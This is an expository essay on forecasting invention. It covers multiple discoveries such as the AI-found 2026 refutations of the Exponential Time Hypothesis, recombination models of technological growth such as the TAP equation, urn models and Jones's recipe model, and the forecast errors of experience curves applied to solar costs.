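The chance model fits Merton's data closely for discoveries with up to four discoverers. Yet in Price's orchard no apple is certain to be picked, and more than a third never are. A long list of multiples is therefore weak evidence that any particular discovery was bound to happen. The model fits poorly in the last row, where Merton has 11 cases. Some discoveries evidently attracted far more people than others, either because they were unusually ready to be made or because news of them spread.

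### Two refutations in two days

A recent multiple discovery concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each puzzle has $n$ variables that can be true or false, and a set of conditions that each involve three variables. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false values meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about $2^n$ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that, for some constant $c > 0$, every method takes at least about $2^{cn}$ steps. If so, a better method can shrink the exponent only by a fixed factor.

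The hypothesis is false. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow explains that an OpenAI model found a method whose running time is roughly

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

That exponent divided by $n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for any $c$. OpenAI announced this result on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. An internal Claude model had found the core of that paper's algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and Anthropic describes the OpenAI result as independent and concurrent. In the ten days before OpenAI's announcement, people at Anthropic could have predicted both the public refutation and its proof.

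Hardly anyone else seems to have predicted it. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow judged that computer scientists were unlikely to soon disprove a group of such assumptions, including a stronger version of this one. His forecast about timing held for ten years. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) is a draft that his co-blogger Bill Gasarch had written about two years before publishing it. In it, Gasarch described three conjectures, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as widely believed and added that he believed them too. AI models refuted all three in October 2026. Aaronson learned of the 3-SAT result when his students came to his office to tell him (*Podcast about the Topic*, 2026).

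By then a vaguer forecast would have been easy. On 6 October OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems, which Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) puts at under 10% of the problems the company gave its AI. Anyone who had read about the release could have predicted that other famous problems would soon be solved. It would have been much harder to predict which ones, or what the answers would be. Someone who correctly predicted that the Exponential Time Hypothesis would be settled in 2026 would probably have expected it to be proved rather than refuted.

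The same month's results barely affected the accuracy of performance forecasts. One of Gasarch's other conjectures concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The best known methods took time proportional to about $n^2$ for a list of $n$ numbers, and most experts thought no method could get below that exponent. Anthropic's method takes time proportional to about $n^{1.9992}$. This refutes the conjecture, but a forecast of 2 for the exponent would have been off by less than a twentieth of one percent. The 3-SAT result matters even less in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

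### What the searchers had in common

The two refutations show that the result was within reach of at least two laboratories, but not that anyone had foreseen it. The 3-SAT result may even have been within reach of people for years, as one of Price's unpicked apples. Within days of the announcements, two researchers posted simpler proofs, and a month later Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. This is only weak evidence, because proofs are generally easier to simplify than to find.

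Still, two discoveries count as two pieces of evidence only if the discoverers worked separately, and a case from July 2026 shows that they can share a lot. Hall's *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* describes two papers, submitted three hours apart, that both prove an efficient form of "unclonable" quantum encryption exists. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, wrote one, and two professors in California wrote the other. Ragavan and one of the professors had heard the same open question at the same institute earlier that month, and both teams gave it to the same newly released model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. However, Ragavan checked and redirected the model's work every two hours, while the professors ran it inside a system designed to propose and criticize solutions.

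Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, so the new model is the obvious explanation for the timing. The two papers are good evidence that this model could solve the problem, but much weaker evidence that two separate lines of research had converged on a solution.

Information can also leak. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, in 88 hours. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, this is partly one discovery counted twice.

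These explanations have different consequences. If the answer leaked, the second discovery adds almost no evidence. Shared background doesn't weaken the evidence in the same way, because it is what Ogburn and Thomas had in mind. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus on population, which helps explain why both could arrive at natural selection. The 3-SAT case looks more like shared background. Both laboratories' models learned from much the same published mathematics, and both companies were aiming at famous problems. There is no sign of a leak, and Anthropic's model had its algorithm ten days before OpenAI announced anything. The one-day gap between the papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company with an unpublished result has good reason to hurry when a rival announces the same one, but Anthropic would still have had the algorithm if OpenAI had never tried 3-SAT.

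## What models of recombination say about the pace of invention

Kauffman's and Popper's arguments are about what people will invent, and neither rules out forecasting how many inventions there will be or how fast the best ones will improve. Economists, mathematicians and physicists have tried to work out both with models that treat an invention as an item with no name or use.

The models predict very different paces of invention. In one, the number of items grows slowly for a long time and then rises sharply towards infinity. In another, novelties become rarer over time. In a model from economics, the number of possible combinations explodes, yet productivity grows by a steady percentage each year. All of them assume that existing things make new ones possible, so the differences must come from their other assumptions.

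### The growth equation

Koppl, Kauffman and two colleagues proposed the explosive model in 2018, as a formal version of the theory of the adjacent possible. It takes four steps to build:

1. Count the kinds of item that exist in period $t$ and call the number $M_t$.
2. For each size $i$, there are $\binom{M_t}{i}$ ways to choose $i$ of these items.
3. Give each such set a probability $\alpha_i$ of yielding something new during the period. A set of one item counts too, since people can improve a thing without adding anything to it.
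4. Add up the expected new items over all sizes, and take away the fraction $\mu$ of old items that fall out of use, as buggies did after the car.

The result is

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\mu)M_t + \sum_{i=1}^{M_t} \alpha_i \binom{M_t}{i}.$$

The probabilities $\alpha_i$ normally shrink as $i$ rises, because it is harder to make many parts work together.

*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) uses an extreme case to show how fast the equation's stock of items can grow. The case starts with two items, every combination of two or more succeeds, and nothing is lost. The stock goes from 2 to 3, 7, 127, and then about $10^{38}$. Smaller probabilities of success delay the explosion but don't prevent it. Each extra item at least doubles the number of combinations, so if all combinations are equally likely to work, the wait for the next item falls by half or more. Waits of 1, ½, ¼ and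 so on never total more than 2, however many items arrive.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, modeled items as appearing at random times. They proved that if no items are lost, the number of items reaches infinity in a finite time with probability one. The proof requires little more than some chance that combinations of two or more items succeed. Nobody can make infinitely many things, so the model must stop applying before then.

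### A worked example

Suppose nothing is ever lost, and each extra ingredient multiplies a combination's chance of success by the same small number $a$, so that $\alpha_i = a^i$. The binomial theorem then turns the long sum into something short:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} a^i \binom{M}{i} = (1+a)^M - 1.$$

If time runs continuously, and $k = \ln(1+a)$, the stock grows at the rate

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = e^{kM} - 1.$$

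The time to explosion from a starting stock $M_0$ is the integral of $1/(e^{kM}-1)$ from $M_0$ to infinity, which is

$$T = -\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(1 - e^{-kM_0}\right).$$

With 10 items and $a = 0.01$, this comes to about 237 periods. Someone living through them would see the following.

| Items | Growth per period | Periods left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 237 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 94 |
| 100 | 1.7% | 46 |
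| 200 | 3.2% | 15 |
| 500 | 29% | 0.7 |

For most of the run, this looks like ordinary exponential growth. After 143 periods there are 50 items, and the growth rate has risen only from 1.0% to 1.3%. A forecaster who extrapolated that rate would expect about 170 items after another 94 periods, but the equation gives infinity by then.

The equation would help a forecaster only if they also knew $a$. Doubling $a$ from 0.01 to 0.02 brings the explosion forward from period 237 to period 87. A 10% error moves it to period 207 if $a$ is 0.011, or 274 if $a$ is 0.009. Chance matters less. For the same starting point, Steel and colleagues calculate a mean of about 242 periods, with a standard deviation of about 12. (Their mean is slightly later because their items arrive whole, one at a time.) So even a forecaster who knew the success rate of combinations to within 10% could be further off because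 of that error than because of chance, and nobody knows the rate that precisely for real technology.

Losses make forecasting harder. Steel and colleagues proved that with a constant loss rate, the stock of inventions either explodes or dies out. In their ten simulations with losses of 1% per period, it exploded in seven and died out in three. Cortês and colleagues looked at a case where the critical loss rate is 0.5%. The explosion came after 85 periods with no losses, after 167 with losses of 0.4%, and after 686 with losses of 0.4999%, but never came with losses of 1%.

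### Exponential growth that gives no warning

In another version of the equation, Cortês and colleagues separate the improvement of single items from the combining of several. Single items yield new ones at a rate of 1% per period, while each larger combination has a one-in-a-million chance of yielding one. The stock grows almost exactly exponentially until about period 210, when it reaches roughly 17 items, and then explodes. At 12 items, some 35 periods earlier, combinations supply about 3% of the growth, which is too little to detect in any realistic data.

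Cortês and colleagues conclude that the timing of an explosion is "essentially impossible to predict in advance". That is a bit strong for the example in the table, where growth is visibly speeding up 46 periods before the explosion. It is fair for the version with separate rates, at least for anyone who has only the curve. Someone who could measure how often combinations succeed could calculate the date.

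This is awkward for trend extrapolation, because a long, clean exponential is exactly the kind of record that makes a forecaster confident.

### Explosion dates from real data

People have long used such curves to predict dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population since the year 1. The curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, whereas the actual population is about 8 billion.

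Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Physical modelling of global macrosystems evolution*, derive that curve from the growth equation by keeping only pairs, reasoning that people reproduce in pairs. Their fit, which uses data up to 2020, has the curve reaching infinity in 2054.6, give or take 0.6 years. That margin reflects only the scatter of the data around the curve, not the chance that the curve is wrong. The fitted equation gives an increase of about 100 million people in the year after the data end, but the actual increase averaged about 75 million a year from 2020 to 2023.

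Bellina and colleagues also fit two lists of turning points in the history of the universe and life, such as the Cambrian explosion and the invention of agriculture. Fitting one list puts the explosion in 2027, with an error of 2.7 years. Fitting the other, which stops earlier, puts it in 2004, with an error of 11.2 years. They acknowledge that the predicted date depends on where the data end, and repeat an old illustration in which Charlemagne, using population data up to his own time, would have put the singularity 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have put it 30 years ahead.

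In their most useful example for technology, growth doesn't explode. Each US patent carries codes for the technologies it uses, so a patent is a combination of codes. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1900, while the number of distinct codes has grown linearly. The growth equation fits this well if codes are treated as the ingredients and patents as the products. By 2020 there were 160,586 codes, and each new code was accompanied by about 821 new patents.

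The patent version of the equation does not explode because a new patent does not automatically become a new code. In the original equation, every product immediately becomes an ingredient, and that feedback causes the explosion. The patent version also relates the number of patents to the number of codes rather than to time, so forecasting the number of patents in 2035 requires a separate forecast of codes.

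### Is it just curve fitting?

Defenders of the growth equation also want to use it to explain the Industrial Revolution. In *Explaining Technology*, a short book from 2023, Koppl, Kauffman and others fit it to 2,000 years of world output, which barely grew for most of that time and then rose sharply. ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025), written by the person who wrote the theory's computer simulations, reports an almost perfect fit "after adjusting the parameter values appropriately".

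The book sets the chance that a plausible combination yields a valuable new good at 0.0006 per period, and at zero for any combination of more than four components. It presents the close fit of these "Spartan assumptions" as a strength. In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Diamond (2026) replies that they fit only because they were chosen to fit, and he asks what evidence besides the fit supports the 0.0006 figure.

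In this version, the long plateau results from restricting combinations to four components, as Diamond suspected. The probabilities Diamond reports follow the formula $1/(6i)^2$. With 30 items in stock, the equation yields about 0.04 new items per period if it stops at four components, and about 90 if the same formula continues to larger combinations.

But a plateau doesn't always depend on limiting the number of components that can be combined. In Steel and colleagues' example, the probabilities fall much faster with each extra component, and stopping at four only moved the average time of the explosion from period 242 to about 250. Someone can also join a pencil's eraser to its brass band first and then use the result as a single component, which weakens Diamond's complaint that even a pencil has five components.

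The defenders' best reply is that they didn't tune the general shape. Steel and colleagues proved that nearly any choice of probabilities gives a slow start followed by an explosion, so only the date needs fitting. This reply is less convincing because other theories can give the same shape. As Steel and colleagues themselves point out, an ordinary growth model would do so if the rate of invention rose over a century or two for outside reasons, such as mass production and better transport.

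A second test uses patent citations. A patent's descendants are the patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on. Most patents have few descendants, but a few have very many. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the counts for millions of US patents fall along a line with a slope of 1.30. ProSocial World reports that simulations of the equation gave slopes from 1.10 to 1.35, depending on the parameters. This is a mild test, though a slope of 2 would have counted against the theory. Diamond objects that patent examiners, rather than inventors, add about 40% of the citations.

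He has a more basic objection to the book's fit with economic output, which requires treating the number of kinds of goods as a measure of productive knowledge. The assembly line was a great advance in knowledge, but Henry Ford used it to make enormous numbers of identical black cars, which raised output without increasing the variety of goods.

### An urn that adds new colours

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, build the adjacent possible into a much calmer model. Imagine an urn holding $N_0$ balls of different colours. Each colour stands for something a person might do or make, and each draw stands for one event. The rules are:

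- Draw a ball at random, note its colour, and put it back with $\rho$ more balls of that colour. Familiar things become more likely to recur.
- If the colour has never come up before, also add $\nu + 1$ balls, each of a brand-new colour. These are the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.

After $N$ draws that have produced $D$ different colours, the urn holds $N_0 + \rho N + (\nu+1)D$ balls. Of these, $N_0 + \nu D$ have colours that nobody has drawn yet, since each novelty adds $\nu + 1$ such balls and uses up one. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is therefore

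$$\frac{dD}{dN} = \frac{N_0 + \nu D}{N_0 + \rho N + (\nu+1)D}.$$

If $\rho$ is larger than $\nu$, repeats gradually swamp the urn. The right-hand side approaches $\nu D/\rho N$, and the solution is

$$D \propto N^{\nu/\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and $\nu = 2$, for example, the exponent is one half, so it takes four times as many draws to double the number of novelties. If $\nu$ is larger than $\rho$, the number of novelties eventually grows in proportion to the number of draws. It cannot grow faster, because each draw yields at most one novelty.

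Tria and colleagues compared this with four sets of records: words in texts, songs played online, edits to Wikipedia pages, and tags on things such as photographs. In all four, the number of different items grew as a power of the number of events, with an exponent below one. Linguists already knew this pattern in texts as Heaps' law. Related novelties also clustered much more than they did after the researchers shuffled the records.

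The rule that novelties open up further novelties affects how fast new colours appear. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with an older urn in which new colours appear but don't lead to others, and the number of colours in that urn grows only logarithmically. Other details matter less. According to *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025), adding a different number of extra copies when a colour is new doesn't change the long-run exponents.

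The urn is an incomplete model of technology. Most of the novelties in these data are somebody's first encounter with a song or a web page, which is very different from inventing something like the transistor. Tria and colleagues also say that recombination happens in a "black box" in their model. And because the urn measures time in draws, working out a yearly pace requires a separate estimate of how fast the number of attempts grows. If the exponent is one half and the number of attempts grows by 5% a year, novelties grow by about 2.5% a year.

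The adjacent possible keeps expanding in both the growth equation and the urn model. In the growth equation, every possible combination is tried in every period, so the number of attempts grows explosively along with the number of possibilities. In the urn model, there is only one attempt per step, however many colours are available. The pace of invention therefore depends heavily on how many things people can try, as Weitzman also concluded.

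### The best recipe

Counting inventions also leaves out how good they are. When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations about the vast number of possible combinations, his colleague George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) builds a model around this point. Each combination of ingredients is a recipe with a productivity drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and people use only the best recipe found so far.

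How fast does the best one improve? Suppose the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds $x$ is $e^{-\theta x}$, which statisticians call an exponential tail. After $K$ recipes, the best is typically near the level that about one recipe in $K$ exceeds:

$$K e^{-\theta x} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{\ln K}{\theta}.$$

This is very slow. Doubling the number of recipes adds only a fixed amount to the best one. But $n$ ingredients make $K = 2^n$ recipes, since each ingredient is either in or out, and then

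$$x = \frac{n \ln 2}{\theta}.$$

The number of recipes grows exponentially with the number of ingredients, but the productivity of the best recipe grows with the logarithm of the number of recipes, so it rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million and doubles the productivity of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the productivity of the best recipe.

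The result depends on the tail. In a Pareto distribution, which has a fat tail, the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as $x^{-\beta}$, and the same reasoning gives

$$K x^{-\beta} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad x = K^{1/\beta} = 2^{n/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, going from 10 ingredients to 20 now makes the best recipe 32 times as good. If ingredients grow at a steady percentage rate, the growth rate of productivity rises exponentially. Productivity is still finite at every date, unlike the stock of items in the growth equation. Jones works out several other cases.

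| Distribution of productivity | Best of $K$ recipes grows like | If ingredients grow at a steady rate $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (very thin tail) | $\ln(\ln K)$ | the same absolute gain each year |
| Normal | $\sqrt{\ln K}$ | steady growth at $g/2$ |
| Exponential | $\ln K$ | steady growth at $g$ |
| Lognormal | $e^{\sqrt{\ln K}}$ | ever faster growth |
| Pareto | $K^{1/\beta}$ | ever faster growth |

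The lognormal case is a little worrying because a lognormal distribution looks ordinary. The forecast depends on how common extremely good recipes are, and nobody has yet seen any better than today's best.

Jones looks for indirect evidence in patents. Whatever the distribution, the chance that the next recipe beats all $K$ earlier ones is about $1/K$, just as today has a one-in-$K$ chance of being the hottest of $K$ similar days. The number of record-breaking recipes per year therefore stays constant if the total number of recipes grows by a constant percentage, but rises exponentially if the total grows as $2^n$, with $n$ itself growing exponentially.

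American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, so the rate looked constant. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to Americans. Academic publications have grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970. The number of record-breaking ideas therefore seems to be rising, while economic growth has been fairly steady. Jones infers that each new idea brings a smaller proportional improvement than it would if the quality of ideas had a Pareto tail.

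This evidence is suggestive at best, because changes in patent law may have changed what counts as a patent. Jones therefore also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents that other researchers identified from the patents' text. That count rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002. Growth in income per person did not jump in the same way.

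Two of the model's assumptions are also hard to believe. One is that people can test every recipe, when just 270 ingredients allow more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones answers that experts can rule out bad combinations, such as chicken ice cream, without trying them, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. That is often true, but Edison still had to try thousands of filaments for his light bulb.

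The other assumption is that recipes are independent draws, even if they differ by a single ingredient. Jones expects the result to survive if the resemblance between recipes fades quickly. Otherwise, there are far fewer than $2^n$ independent draws. If there were only about $n^2$, the best recipe would improve with $\ln n$. Ingredients growing at a constant percentage rate would then add the same absolute gain each year, and the percentage growth rate of the best recipe would fall.

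### What a forecaster still has to supply

None of these models identifies the next invention, and none gives a date without numbers from outside. The growth equation gives the shape of a curve once we supply the success rates and losses. The urn model gives the share of attempts that will be novel, but not the number of attempts. Jones's model gives the growth rate of the best recipe if we know the tail of the productivity distribution and how fast ingredients accumulate. In his full model, the growth of ingredients depends on growth in the number of researchers, so if that number stops growing, productivity growth fades towards zero.

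Jones's model explains how the results of invention can be regular even when the inventions themselves are surprises. With an exponential tail, the productivity of the best recipe varies by luck with a standard deviation of about $1.28/\theta$, however many recipes there are. With 100 ingredients, the best recipe's productivity is about $70/\theta$, so luck shifts it by only about 2%. A forecaster could therefore predict that productivity quite closely without knowing which of the $2^{100}$ recipes would be best. With a Pareto tail, the effect of luck grows in proportion to the best recipe's productivity, so this advantage disappears.

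We would expect a long, steady trend from Jones's model with a thin tail, for as long as the ingredients keep growing at the same rate. We would also expect one from the growth equation with separate rates for single items and combinations, right up to the explosion. A forecaster can't tell from the trend alone which of the two applies.

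## Experience curves and the size of their forecast errors

Researchers can't tell from a steady trend how long it will last, but they can test how far off forecasts based on such trends would have been in the past. They have run thousands of these tests, called hindcasts, on cost records for more than 50 products, from transistors to beer, mostly using two formulas.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

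The older formula comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of the cost of making aircraft. *Wright's law* is the claim that the cost of one unit falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles:

$$c = a\,y^{-\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is the unit cost, $y$ is the number of units made so far, $a$ is the cost of the first unit, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of $y$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-\alpha}$. A typical reported value of this factor is 0.8, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th. A graph of this relationship is called an *experience curve*.

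The other formula generalises Moore's observation about computer chips to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

$$c = c_0\,e^{-\mu t}$$

Under Moore's law, cost depends only on the time $t$, so buying more of a technology does not make it cheaper sooner. This matters to buyers because Wright's law implies that a government can speed up the fall in the cost of solar panels by buying more of them.

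Unfortunately, the historical record hardly distinguishes the two. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that $y = y_0 e^{gt}$. Solving for $t$ and putting the result into Moore's law gives

$$c = c_0\left(\frac{y}{y_0}\right)^{-\mu/g},$$

which is Wright's law with $\alpha = \mu/g$. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. If $\mu$ is 0.10 and $g$ is 0.30, the cost falls by about 21% with each doubling of production. That would be a perfect experience curve, even if experience had nothing to do with the fall.

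*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to test six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially for almost every technology, and the measured values of $\alpha$ clustered tightly around $\mu/g$. A formula combining the two laws fitted past data well but forecast badly, as models with too many free parameters often do. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few cases of non-exponential production to tell the two laws apart.

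Cumulative production is smooth partly because it is a running total, so one bad year barely changes it. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Farmer and five colleagues work out by how much. If yearly production grows at an average rate $g$ that varies with standard deviation $\sigma_q$, the growth rate of the total varies with standard deviation

$$\sigma_x \approx \sigma_q\sqrt{\tanh(g/2)}.$$

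If annual production grows by an average of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production has a standard deviation of only about 2 points.

They also tested the two laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though they gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess.

### How blind trial and error can make a smooth curve

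Neither formula explains why costs fall so regularly. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers one explanation. It treats a technology as a set of $n$ components, each with its own cost. A component can be a part of a product or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room. A factory might use a forklift for this step at first and a conveyor belt later.

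Changing one component can affect others, since a conveyor belt may need a different floor plan. In the simplest version of the model, each component affects $d$ components, counting itself. Innovation then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the $d$ components that it affects.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise keep the old ones.

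Start with a single component whose new costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is $c$, the chance that a new draw beats it is also $c$, and a successful draw cuts the cost in half on average. The average rate of change is therefore about

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -\frac{c}{2}\times c = -\frac{c^2}{2}.$$

In this approximation, the cost falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of attempts. The approximation gets the shape right but not the exact level, since the true average cost after $t$ attempts is $1/(1+t)$. Each success cuts the cost by a similar fraction, but successes become rarer as the cost falls, and together these effects produce a power law.

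With $d$ linked components, several random draws have to come out well together. The chance that they add up to less than $c$ shrinks in proportion to $c^d$, while a success still removes some fraction of $c$. So

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = -K c^{d+1}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad c \propto t^{-1/d}$$

once $t$ is large, where $K$ is a constant. When $d$ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. When $d$ is 3, it takes eight times as many.

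The full result has one more number, $\gamma$, which measures how rare very cheap versions of a component are. If the chance of drawing a cost below $c$ is proportional to $c^\gamma$ when $c$ is small, the exponent in Wright's law is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{\gamma d}.$$

If $\gamma d = 3$, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost to about 80% of what it was, which is the typical value in real data. Having more components delays the start of this long-run rate but doesn't change it. Progress is slower when there are more links between the components.

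In real designs, some components have more links to other components than others do. A component improves at the rate of the easiest change that includes it, and the slowest-improving component eventually dominates the total cost. If several components are equally slow, the random variation in their progress averages out and the cost curve falls smoothly, but if one component is slowest, the curve falls in steps.

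The model is a crude form of recombination, replacing one element with another without using any information about either. As in Jones's model of recipes, costs follow a regular pattern even though individual inventions are unpredictable, and the rate of improvement depends on the extreme end of a probability distribution. Kauffman, the main critic of listing future uses, co-authored the more complicated model that McNerney and colleagues simplified, so he also helped explain why costs can be predictable.

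Engineers don't draw designs at random, and they often change which parts affect which. Experience is also measured in attempts in the model but in units produced in the data, so the model yields Wright's law only if attempts rise in step with production. The main prediction, that more links between parts mean slower improvement, has some support. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) reports that a test with patent data supported the analysis. But *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) notes that a related property, how modular a technology is, explains only a small part of the differences in improvement rates. So far, the model explains why a curve could be smooth better than it predicts how steep a new one will be.

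### Measuring the errors

Farmer and Lafond studied how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. They started with 66 technologies and kept 53, dropping 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity.

They assumed that each technology follows a *random walk with drift*. If $y_t$ now stands for the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - \mu + n_t,$$

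where $\mu$ is the average yearly fall and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $s$. A value of $s = 0.1$ means that the cost typically lands about 10% above or below where the trend would have put it that year.

A random-walk forecast differs from the usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past costs. Suppose a shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20%. Someone using the straight line would expect the price to return to it. In a random walk the increase is permanent, so the next forecast starts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that random-walk forecasts were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

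The forecasting rule is very simple. Take the average yearly change over the last $m$ years, and continue it from the latest cost for $h$ years. There are two sources of error:

- Each future year brings a new shock with variance $s^2$. After $h$ years these add up to $hs^2$.
- The estimated average change is itself slightly wrong, with variance $s^2/m$. The forecast repeats this mistake every year, which adds $h^2s^2/m$.

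The variance of the forecast error is therefore

$$s^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

When $h$ equals $m$, the two sources contribute equally. When $h$ is larger, most of the expected error comes from not knowing the true rate of improvement. This is a particular problem for young trends, including many in AI.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made every hindcast they could from six years of data, which gives five yearly changes. They looked up to 20 years ahead and got 6,391 forecasts. They then divided each error by the technology's own estimated $s$ and by the growth in error expected for that number of years. If the theory is right, a one-year forecast for milk and a 20-year forecast for transistors should then have errors from the same distribution. (It is a Student $t$ distribution, which looks like a bell curve with fatter tails, because $s$ is also an estimate.)

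The errors grew with time about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simple formula allows. Farmer and Lafond concluded that shocks tend to persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. They made each year's shock equal to $v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$, where the $v$'s are independent and $\theta$ measures how much of one year's surprise carries over. If $s$ still denotes the standard deviation of the whole yearly shock, and $A$ is short for $h + h^2/m$, the error variance becomes

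$$s^2\left[A + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}A - 1\right)\right].$$

With $\theta = 0.63$, the errors for different technologies and periods fell close to a single curve. In simulations of the model, deviations at least as large as those in the real data occurred 16% to 21% of the time, so the data gave no good reason to reject the model.

The value $\theta = 0.63$ is uncertain. Farmer and Lafond chose it because it matched the size of the forecast errors. When they estimated $\theta$ from the individual cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and simulations with that value did not fit the errors. The records are too short to show which value is right, but $\theta$ may be compensating for something else the model leaves out. In practice, using 0.63 adds a safety margin by widening the error bands on long-range forecasts by up to about 38%. *How well do experience curves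 predict technological progress?* used a smaller correlation of 0.19, which widens them by about 17%.

Two other results are encouraging. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts had smaller errors when they used more years of data, up to the 16 yearly changes tested in the main analysis, so rates of improvement seem fairly stable. The forecasts also had no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, though few records were long enough to check.

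### A worked example

Suppose a technology has $s = 0.1$ and we have 10 past yearly changes. For a forecast 10 years ahead, the simple formula gives a variance of $0.01 \times (10 + 10) = 0.2$, so the standard deviation of the log cost is about 0.45. Since $e^{0.45}$ is about 1.6, an error of one standard deviation means the true cost is the forecast multiplied or divided by 1.6. Unlike this example, the table includes the correction for persistent shocks.

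| Years ahead | One standard deviation, independent shocks | With $\theta = 0.63$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.1 |
| 5 | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.8 |
| 20 | factor of 2.2 | factor of 2.8 |

About a third of outcomes should fall outside these ranges. With persistent shocks, a range wide enough for 95% of outcomes 20 years ahead runs from about one-eighth of the forecast to eight times the forecast. It should be wider still if we estimated $s$ from the same 10 changes.

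A planner may care more about when a cost will reach some target. The corrected error for a forecast 10 years ahead is 0.59 in the logarithm of the cost. If the cost is falling by 10% a year, that error equals about six years of progress, so a cost forecast to reach its target in 10 years could easily reach it six years late.

Technologies that improve faster are also more erratic, so the date when they will reach a given cost is not much easier to predict. Across the 53 technologies, $s$ was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. By that relationship, the same forecast could be off by about seven years for a technology improving at 5% a year, and about five years for one improving at 40%. The corresponding errors in cost are a factor of about 1.4 for the slower technology and about 7 for the faster one.

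### How the solar forecasts have held up

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast used prices up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt. Their formula gives a middle forecast of about $0.45 for 2019, with a one-standard-deviation range of $0.27 to $0.76. Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* gives an actual price of $0.38, or about $0.34 in 2013 dollars. The price fell faster than the middle forecast but stayed within the range. The two price series come from slightly different sources, so a difference of a few cents means little.

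Nagy and colleagues had made a longer forecast from data ending in 2009. They expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. A constant percentage decline between those forecasts gives about 3.5 cents for 2025. They put large plants at two-thirds of the home cost, or about 2.3 cents. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) reports an actual figure of 4.4 cents for large plants, though inflation accounts for part of the gap. The actual figure is within the forecast's expected error, but that error is large. The range for 2030 runs from 0.4 to 11 cents, so few plausible costs would fall outside it.

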